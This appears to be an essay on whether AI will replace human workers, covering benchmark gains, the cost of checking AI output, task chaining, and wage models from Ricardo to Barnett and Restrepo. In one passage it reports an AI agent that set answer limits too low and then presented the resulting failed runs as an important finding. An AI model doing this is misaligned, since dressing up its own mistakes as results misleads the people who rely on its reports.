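AI has improved so quickly at real work that anyone who concluded in 2025 that it did well only on tests would have had to revise that opinion several times since. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Hinchcliffe calculates that it doubled roughly every three months, and warns that a percentage cannot keep doubling. On Epoch's own tasks, the best model met 65% of the criteria in October 2026 and 82% in November. Epoch had already removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect AI to do more tasks acceptably in the same way.

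Test scores have also been a fair guide to which model does better work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in October, and their results on the Remote Labor Index are nearly identical (21.3% and 20.8%). Fable 5.2 then took the lead on both. Step 3 needs this kind of relationship, which resembles the finding that people with higher scores do better work on average. The relationship is not exact, since GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but 17 points behind on Epoch's own work. Three or four models are also far too few to calculate a figure comparable to the validity of a hiring test.

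The replacement argument does not strictly depend on test scores predicting anything, because an employer can try an AI system on the work itself. If the system does the work well, it makes no difference whether it has a general factor or would fail at something else. This is a good reply to the calculator example, since calculators have no general intelligence but still replaced the people who did arithmetic by hand. On this view, uneven abilities determine the order in which AI takes over tasks but do not protect any task for long.

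Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes how far the unevenness has shrunk. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) for this purpose as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the cause, and the remaining gaps are harder to describe. The definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and Mollick notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

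The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics and physics, where AI has done work that no person had managed. In 2026 an OpenAI system produced a proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous open question about the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours they also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in the 1990s, into a form that a computer can check. Coaching for a test cannot explain the solutions to the open problems, which had no known answers to learn from.

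These successes fit Hong and colleagues' finding at Epoch that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one case GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person who understood the purpose of the experiment would probably have looked for a mistake in the set-up.

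A mathematical proof is much easier to verify than a research finding, because the program Lean can check every step. People must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists OpenAI appointed have affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version.

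## When an employer would choose an AI agent over a person

The fourth step of the replacement argument is that employers will choose the more capable agent for cognitive tasks if it costs no more. The relevant cost is that of finished work the employer can use, which includes checking the result and redoing the task if the result is not good enough. The fee for an AI agent is often the smallest part of this cost. A more capable agent lowers some of the other costs but not all of them.

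### The cost of a usable result

Suppose that a person would do a task for a wage w. The employer can instead let an AI agent try first, at a cost of a, and pay someone c to check the result. The result is acceptable with probability p. If it is not, the person does the task after all, for w. Trying the agent first therefore costs a + c + (1 − p)w on average, which is less than w when

a + c < p·w

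An AI agent is worth using when the attempt and the check together cost less than the expected saving in wages. With a wage of $60, an 80% chance of success and a $2 attempt, the expected saving in wages is $48, so using the agent saves money if checking costs less than $46. If checking costs $20, the average cost of the task falls from $60 to $34.

The condition gives the agent only one try and treats a rejected attempt as worthless, although a person can often repair a draft faster than they could start again. Both assumptions make AI look worse than it is. But the condition assumes that the check catches every bad result, and it leaves out delays and setup costs. It also assumes that the person's own work is always acceptable.

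Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied the same formula to OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, which cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing an AI's version took another expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The researchers counted the AI's version as acceptable only if the reviewer rated it better than the expert's.

| Model | How often reviewers preferred its work | Average cost per task if the model tries first | Compared with the expert alone ($361) |
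|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | 11% more |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $342 | 5% less |
| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | 11% less |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | 15% less |

GPT-5 failed to beat the expert about six times in ten, yet letting it try first cut the average cost by 15%. An agent can therefore be worse than a person at a task and still be the cheaper choice. GPT-4o's attempts cost only about seven cents each, but it succeeded so rarely that reviewing its work cost more than its successes saved. On these figures, a model had to beat the expert about a quarter of the time for the savings to cover the cost of review.

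The result also depends on what an employer will accept. Other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human expert. They rated about 29% of GPT-5's versions as bad or catastrophic, and most often rated them as acceptable but weaker than the expert's. An employer willing to accept anything usable would therefore have accepted roughly 82% of GPT-5's work, and the average cost would have been about $150.

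All four models are now out of date. Acceptance rates have risen, and as they rise, review becomes the main cost. A free model whose work was always acceptable would still have cost $86 a task to review, about a quarter of the expert's wage. Review also limits the time saved, as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times as fast as the experts, but with a 109-minute review the whole process could be at most 3.6 times as fast.

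### What checking costs

Checking can also make an agent more expensive than a person, even when the agent is more accurate. Suppose a person gets a task right 90% of the time and an agent 95%, but checking the agent's answer means redoing most of the work, for $58. With the other figures as before, trying the agent first costs 2 + 58 + 0.05 × 60 = $63, compared with $60 for the person.

A firm that knew both error rates would skip the check, because the agent's unchecked work would be more reliable than the person's and would cost $2. But a firm seldom knows how often a new system fails at the firm's tasks. By Lijo's formula, it would have to check about 300 results in a row without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The agent's rare mistakes may also do more damage than a person's.

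Lijo treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely than the last to find a mistake. Suppose a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. A worker should then check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain a mistake, for less than a minute if 1% do, and not at all if fewer than about 0.85% do. At both 10% and 1%, mistakes get through in 0.85% of cases. In this model, a more accurate AI saves checking time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking.

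People who trust an AI too much don't check its work enough. In an experiment that Lijo reanalyses, researchers deliberately gave management consultants a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got the right answer. Saving 11.5 minutes was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

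In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of checking a task rises with the time it takes for a mistake to show and with the checker's wage, and falls with the checker's experience. A programmer learns within moments that code does not run, but an investor may need years to learn that an investment was bad. Experienced people can often spot a mistake before it does harm, but they are paid more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a novice but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

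Growing computing power and knowledge keep making it cheaper to automate tasks, but checking the work depends on the limited hours of experts. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing number of tasks that AI can do cheaply but that are too expensive to check. They think many firms will use AI for these tasks anyway, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

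This conclusion depends on people continuing to do the checking. Software can already check a mathematical proof or test a piece of code, and Catalini and colleagues count any such check as machine work. Part of their claim that human checking will stay scarce is therefore true by definition. They also warn that when AI checks AI, both may miss the same errors. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, which supports the warning.

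However, AI checkers can work well when they have reliable facts to check against. Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, and let it look up the official company accounts at a stated cost. When the prompt correctly stated an error rate of 10% or more, the model looked up every line and caught every wrong figure. When the prompt stated a rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the model usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

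### Steps that depend on one another

The condition applies to a single task, but most jobs consist of many tasks that depend on one another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates this with a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, neither of whom is any use because every part has to go right.

Economists call this the O-ring idea, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, the quality of the whole is the quality of its parts multiplied together. If each of five steps goes right 90% of the time, all five go right 59% of the time.

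Automating some steps of a task can make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose that AI takes over four of the five steps and does them perfectly. A person who now improves the last step from 90% to 100% raises the whole task's success rate by 10 percentage points, compared with less than 7 when the other steps were unreliable. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), made this argument about automation in general.

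Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, so automating part of a job can raise the worker's earnings. Automating one task also changes whether automating another is profitable, so firms may have to automate several at once or none. Workers can benefit in this way only while some task still needs a person.

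Dependence between steps can also work against people, because a firm may let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. Demirer, Horton and colleagues call this a chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Suppose a job has three steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes a person 10 minutes, whether it does one step or all three. If the person checks every step and has the agent repeat any failure, each step takes 10/0.9 ≈ 11 minutes of the person's time on average, or 33 minutes in all. If the agent does all three steps before each check and redoes them all after a failure, an attempt succeeds only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, but the person spends just 10/0.73 ≈ 14 minutes on average.

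Now suppose the person could do the middle step by hand in five minutes, which is faster than spending 11 minutes supervising the agent on it. Doing so would break the chain, so the first and last steps would each need their own check, and the job would take 11 + 5 + 11 = 27 minutes. The firm does better to give the agent all three steps, even though the person is more efficient at the middle one.

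To test the idea, the researchers compared the order of steps in many occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's AI. People tended to give AI several steps in a row. Among occupations with the same number of AI-suitable steps, those whose steps were scattered through the work used AI less. The evidence is indirect, because a language model supplied the order of the steps. The theory also assumes that checking the final result reveals any earlier failure. Such a check may miss failures, as the bathroom project on the Remote Labor Index shows, where an attractive image hid a crude 3D model.

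Programming provides the best evidence on how much dependent steps hold back the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They wrote about 17 times as many lines, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

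The researchers attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and managing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and at zero, no amount of one can replace the other. In a simplified process that weights AI output A and human effort H equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a final output of (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If A and H start out equal, doubling A raises final output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%.

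Extra releases may not be worth much either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not, and a growing share of apps have hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

One company tried to double its output with AI and ran into the same limit. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. The main estimate is that AI itself multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, although two alternative methods put the gain below 20%. The total number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only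 half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check.

The firm handled this mostly by having people check less. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many human reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that the firm had been checking more than it needed to. But that is a crude measure of quality, and some faults take years to appear. The AI was no longer cheap, at $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

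*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed some. This gap disappears when the study adjusts for how much each contributor submits. Among the heaviest users of automation, however, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

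Some of the work of checking falls on people who had no part in the decision to use AI. Scientific American reports that engineers have had to help colleagues finish software that AI had half completed, and that low-quality AI contributions take up the time of volunteers who maintain free software. A manager who leaves this time out of c will choose AI too often.

### Whom an AI assistant helps most

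An employer can also keep the person and supply AI as an assistant. If AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, cognitive ability will matter less for pay. Loury's comparison with eyeglasses suggests this will happen, but his example of the good lawyer who pulls further ahead suggests the opposite.

In most early studies, AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who received an AI assistant. The less skilled workers solved 30% more problems an hour, and the quality of their work rose. The most skilled gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar findings among programmers and writers. In a writing experiment, people with ChatGPT took 40% less time and earned 18% higher marks, and the weakest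 writers gained most. One explanation is that AI gives beginners knowledge that experienced workers already have.

Later studies are more mixed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million code contributions in which the least experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. Bigoni and colleagues also cite a chess study in which AI feedback helped strong players more than weak ones.

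Neither pattern is clear in the studies from 2026. At the company that wanted to double its output, adopting AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior ones and 39% among the grade above, though the differences between these three groups could be due to chance. Managers, who had written little code before, gained 86%. Among the developers that Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed, the less active gained most, but developers may be less active for reasons other than lack of skill. Neither study assigned AI at random.

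The results differ partly because AI usually helps with some of a worker's tasks and not others. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models workers who each do two tasks, with output equal to the square root of the product of their two skills. Suppose an able worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and a weak worker has a skill of 1 at both, so their outputs are 4 and 1. If AI raises everyone's skill to 4 on one task, the weak worker's output rises to 2 and the able worker's stays at 4, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.

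Two workers who produce the same amount can end up producing different amounts with AI if they have different strengths. If one has skills of 4 and 1 on two tasks and the other has 1 and 4, both produce 2. When AI raises both to 4 on the first task, the first worker still produces 2, but the second now produces 4.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the first case is common in the population as a whole. The second case is more likely inside a firm, where people may hold similar jobs because their strengths offset their weaknesses. A trial within one firm can therefore be a misleading guide to how AI will affect inequality across the economy.

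AI narrows the gap between good and average workers when it supplies the skill that separated them, but widens it when the remaining work, such as judging whether an answer is right, is what able people do best. Bigoni and colleagues expect time pressure to widen the gap too, because weaker workers then struggle to ask the AI good questions and check its answers.

Pay may not follow output. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) argues that changes in a job's pay follow changes in the most expert task it contains. Pay should therefore hold up if AI takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves the hard part. If AI takes over the hard part, more people can do the job, and *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Agglomerations) points out that employment may then rise while wages fall.

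A firm may also keep a senior job and abolish the junior one whose task was automated. Trials that compare people who still have jobs miss this effect. The loss of junior jobs could widen inequality even if AI makes the remaining workers more alike. It could also make checking more expensive later because, as Catalini and colleagues note, junior workers would have become the expert checkers.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, show in theory that better AI tools can raise productivity while making pay either more or less equal. This is because productivity suffers most when too few people do some essential task, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into the same few tasks.

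Almost all these studies rank workers by experience or past output. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study of people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984 that used tests of cognitive ability instead, but it concerns the spread of computers rather than AI. Computers raised the productivity of graduates compared with people who had left school earlier, but the gap between high and low scorers with the same education shrank. Lifetime earnings rose most among low-scoring graduates. Bigoni and colleagues caution that much else changed in Britain over those decades and that AI may not have the same effects.

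### Responsibility, licences and the wish for a person

An employer may keep a person because someone has to answer for mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues left rare catastrophes out of their calculation, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much these matter. About 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all its work, were catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers miss one in ten of these, and experts never make such mistakes, the saving of $54 a task disappears once a catastrophe costs more than about $30,000. That is a small sum in medicine or engineering, though perhaps not in marketing.

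This gives a firm a reason to employ someone who can judge the risk, but not necessarily the person who used to do the task. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insurance against AI mistakes along with the AI's work. If they do, the price will include the cost of taking responsibility for mistakes, and that cost will fall as insurers learn how often the systems fail.

Licensing rules protect more work when they reserve the task itself for licensed people, as many courts do by allowing only lawyers to speak for a client, than when they require only a licensed person's signature. Suppose a professional must review and sign the AI's work, and this takes half as long as doing the task. In the example with a $60 wage, checking costs $30 and the average cost of the task falls to $44. The professional spends 30% less time per task on average, so the same number of professionals can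 handle about 43% more tasks. The firm needs fewer professionals unless demand grows by that much.

Customers may also be willing to pay more for a person's work. If they will pay h more, the employer loses h each time AI takes over a task, and the condition becomes a + c < p(w − h). If h is $20, checking in the original example would have to cost less than $30 instead of $46.

In some markets, people pay for human performance. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet spectators and sponsors still pay for tournaments between people. Audiences buy concert tickets although recordings cost almost nothing. The person is part of what these customers are buying. Catalini and colleagues expect more work of this kind, based on status and human connection, but this is a prediction from their theory, not a measurement of what customers pay.

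The case is less clear when a customer mainly wants a good result. In the blind comparison that Carl cites, physicians mostly preferred the AI's replies. This shows that the AI could match a doctor's written answers, but the comparison did not test whether a patient would pay more to hear them from a doctor. Summers's frightened patient may want comfort from a nurse as much as a correct diagnosis.

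The premium needed to keep a person in work also grows as AI gets cheaper to use. In the original example, if checking costs $20, customers must pay at least $32.50 extra for the employer to prefer a person. If checking costs $5, they must pay at least $51.25 extra, which is most of the person's wage.

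## Wages when machines are better at everything

If employers come to prefer AI agents for most cognitive tasks, people could still move to other work, as farm workers once moved to factories and offices. The fifth step of the replacement argument is that they will find no other work that pays enough to live on. Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people will have something worth selling even if machines outdo them at everything. The principle is sound, but it does not determine how much people will earn.

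### Comparative advantage with numbers

The English economist David Ricardo used the principle of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trading with a neighbour that makes everything more efficiently. Each producer does best by specialising in whatever requires it to give up the least other output.

Suppose one unit of compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run, can produce either 100 analyses or 10 lessons in an hour, and a person can produce either 2 analyses or 1 lesson. The machine is then 50 times as productive as the person at analysis and 10 times as productive at teaching. But each lesson the machine teaches means 10 fewer analyses, while each lesson a person teaches means only 2 fewer, so people have a comparative advantage in teaching.

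Now suppose there are 10 units of compute and 20 people, and customers want 30 lessons an hour. If machines give all the lessons, three units teach, the other seven produce 700 analyses and the people produce 40, for a total of 740. If the people teach, they give 20 of the lessons, one unit of compute gives the other 10, and the other nine units produce 900 analyses. Customers get the same number of lessons and 160 more analyses.

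Each extra lesson from the machine still means 10 fewer analyses, so a lesson sells for as much as 10 analyses. A person earns five times as much by teaching as by producing analyses. But the machine can give 10 lessons an hour and a person only one, so an hour of teaching earns a person a tenth of the price of an hour of compute, whatever that price is.

| Price of an hour of compute | Price of an analysis | Person's hourly pay for teaching | Person's hourly pay for analysis |
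|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 | $50 | $10 |
| $50 | $0.50 | $5 | $1 |
| $0.20 | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.004 |

Suppose compute is scarce at first and rents for $500 an hour. If anyone can build more of it for $0.20 an hour, competitors will keep adding compute until the price falls to $0.20. A lesson that takes six minutes of compute then costs $0.02, and nobody will pay a person more than that to give one. People still have a comparative advantage in teaching, but someone who gives eight one-hour lessons a day earns at most 16 cents.

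Those 16 cents still buy 80 analyses, because analyses have become cheap too. But pay collapses relative to the price of things that cheap compute doesn't make cheaper, such as the land under a house or a wheat field. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains.

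### Whether compute stays scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the venture capitalist's time is limited and better spent on deals. Smith argues that people will likewise have jobs if compute is limited, since AI needs compute and people do not.

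In Smith's example, an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor. The same compute could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. But this assumes that no more compute is available. If an extra hour of compute cost less than $800, a clinic would do better to buy it and use the AI doctor, even if the human worked for nothing.

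Readers told Smith that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that no amount of abundance would matter, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that demand for compute grows faster than its unit cost falls.

Rising demand keeps a price up only if supply cannot keep pace, and for decades the supply of computing power grew faster than demand. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report in *Discussion*, a comment on a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004. Demand for computing grew enormously over the same years.

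There are better reasons to expect compute to be scarce. Thompson and colleagues report that the price of microprocessors fell by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, and they expect the chips used for AI to eventually meet the same physical limits. Smith cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so these rising costs suggest that energy is not the only obstacle to building more compute.

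However, better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while more efficient hardware was equivalent to only 45 times more.

Progress in algorithms can also change which work suits people best. Suppose the machine in the example learns to give 100 lessons an hour but gets no better at analysis. In the time it takes to give one lesson, the machine can now do one analysis and a person can do two, so people should switch to analysis. Their hourly pay falls from the value of 10 analyses to the value of 2. Smith worries about such reversals. If AI took over medicine for ten years and was then needed for more valuable work, society would need human doctors again, but the medical schools would have withered.

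In 2026, when Smith republished the essay in the newsletter Noahpinion, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not certain, and depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Energy limits both, because people need it too. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

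*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong. The most doubtful of these is a fixed supply of compute. By calling for legal limits, Smith in effect admits that the market alone may not keep compute scarce. In the example, a cap that kept the price of compute at $500 an hour would keep a teacher's pay at $50, but everyone would have fewer analyses and lessons than without it.

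### Barnett's model of wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive. He uses AGI more broadly than Mollick does, to mean technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical work. He estimates the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

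The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b, both between 0 and 1, express how much output depends on labour and on capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. Differentiating the formula gives

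wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage. Barnett reasons that if an AGI can do anything a worker can, each copy counts as another worker. With a = 0.65, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies the wage by 100^(−0.35), or about 0.2, so wages fall by about 80% if capital and technology stay the same.

If capital also grows a hundredfold and b = 0.35, the extra capital multiplies the wage by 100^0.35, or about 5. This exactly cancels the fall, because each worker then has as many factories and roads to work with as before.

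Barnett expects capital to lag behind labour at first. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would be a huge task. Machines could later build more capital, but not more land. Suppose output depends on labour, capital and land with exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold and land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4 + 0.3), or 0.63.

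| What grows a hundredfold | Exponents | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | a = 0.65, b = 0.35 | Falls by 80% |
| Labour and capital | a = 0.65, b = 0.35 | None |
| Labour and capital, with land fixed | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Falls by 37% |
| Capital | a = 0.65, b = 0.35 | Rises fivefold |

Better technology can offset these falls. In the case with fixed land, technology (A) would have to improve by 58% to keep wages from falling. That would take 46 years at 1% a year, or five years at 10%. Barnett therefore thinks wages could well hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts they can do so for ever, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

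Subsistence is also far below today's wages in rich countries. Wages would have to fall by 98% to take a worker from $50,000 a year to $1,000, which is close to the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. With capital and technology fixed, that would take about 70,000 times as much labour. The human population could not grow that much, but software can be copied, so such an increase is not absurd. It is much harder to believe that capital and technology would stay fixed in the meantime.

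In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. If wages fall below what a person needs to survive but remain above the cost of running a machine, the number of machines will keep growing. Machines may eventually need less energy than a person to do the same work.

The odds of one in three and two in three are Barnett's judgement, not a result of the model. In setting them, Barnett allowed for regulations that protect workers, customers who prefer human workers, and people's reluctance to trust AGIs with management and government.

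### Whether AI counts as labour or capital

In a critical reply, *The future of humanity is in management*, Jason Crawford, a writer who runs an organisation that studies technological progress, agrees with Barnett that comparative advantage does not guarantee good wages but asks why the model treats AI as labour. AI consists of chips and software that people buy to get work done, which makes it capital. The choice matters because, in the table, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts wages by 80%, while a hundredfold increase in capital raises them fivefold.

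Capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era, even though power looms replaced weavers and trains replaced wagon drivers. Crawford says this happened because most machines still needed people to operate them, lower prices made customers buy more, and new industries appeared. He expects AI to take over different kinds of work at different times, and people to move up into managing the AI. A programmer would lead a team of AI agents, and far more people would run their own businesses.

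The formula can't settle the question, because it assumes that capital makes workers more productive. A loom does this because it needs someone to run it. An AI agent that needs supervision does too, so Crawford's version fits it. An agent that needs nobody is more like an extra worker, so Barnett's version fits it better. The same system can be capital in one job and labour in another, and it can change from capital to labour as it becomes more reliable.

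Crawford expects that once AI can manage the work too, people would act as a board of directors, setting goals and checking results, and would live on what they own instead of on wages. Barnett also expects people to live comfortably, on investments, government welfare and charity, and says his forecast is about wages, not people's well-being. So the two agree on more than Barnett's title suggests. Both leave open what happens to people who own nothing. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers no longer receive the value of what they produce. People might then need redistribution to maintain their standard of living.

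### The compute that a person saves

In *We Won't be Missed*, which Thompson and colleagues discuss, Restrepo (2025) works out how much people would earn if AI could do all work but compute remained finite. He concludes that an hour of a person's work would be worth the compute needed to do the same work. In the example, one lesson takes the machine a tenth of an hour, so a person's hour of teaching is worth a tenth of an hour of compute.

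In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, output is

Y = A · (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute that could replace all human work, and A is the output per unit of compute. In the example, Q is 10 units and H is 2 units, because 20 people do teaching worth 0.1 units each. At 100 analyses per unit, the combined 12 units are worth 1,200 analyses. This matches the earlier result of 900 analyses plus 30 lessons worth 10 analyses each.

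In Crawford's version capital multiplies what each worker can produce, but this formula adds the output of compute to the output of people, so more compute does not raise wages. If compute in the example grows from 10 units to 1,000, the people still earn 10 analyses an hour each, but their share of income falls from 17% to 0.2%. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income will approach zero.

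This may take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers, which would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. But most jobs don't need everything a brain does. Multiplying numbers, for example, takes so little compute that people no longer do it for a living.

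Restrepo also argues that AI cannot leave workers as a group worse off than they were before. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If AI had reduced their pay below the value of that output, moving would increase total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. In the example, people could always go back to producing 2 analyses an hour for themselves.

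The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also requires other scarce resources, such as land and materials, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

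Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with a world without AI. Today's economy is already partly automated, and machines make many workers more productive. Full automation could therefore lower workers' wages from their current level, even if they still earned more than they would without AI. Restrepo's guarantee also covers only workers' total pay, so some groups could lose a lot.

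How suddenly this happens depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is the limit, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually, because firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. If algorithms are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Workers who still had one task no machine could do would earn high wages until an algorithm could do it, and then their pay would fall suddenly. Smith describes a similar result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

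Some work may never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. Fortune (2026) reported the idea as a finding that most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing.

In Restrepo's model, firms leave supplementary work to people only while paying them costs less than the compute that could do it. People might therefore keep many familiar jobs, but without the rising wages that growth used to bring.

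### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink just as that of farm horses had until tractors replaced them all. He had written in 1982 that computers were taking over mental work, from simple tasks to increasingly complex ones (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

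Demand for horses held up for a long time despite technological progress. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives several English examples. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but lower costs increased the amount of freight. Railways then replaced long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

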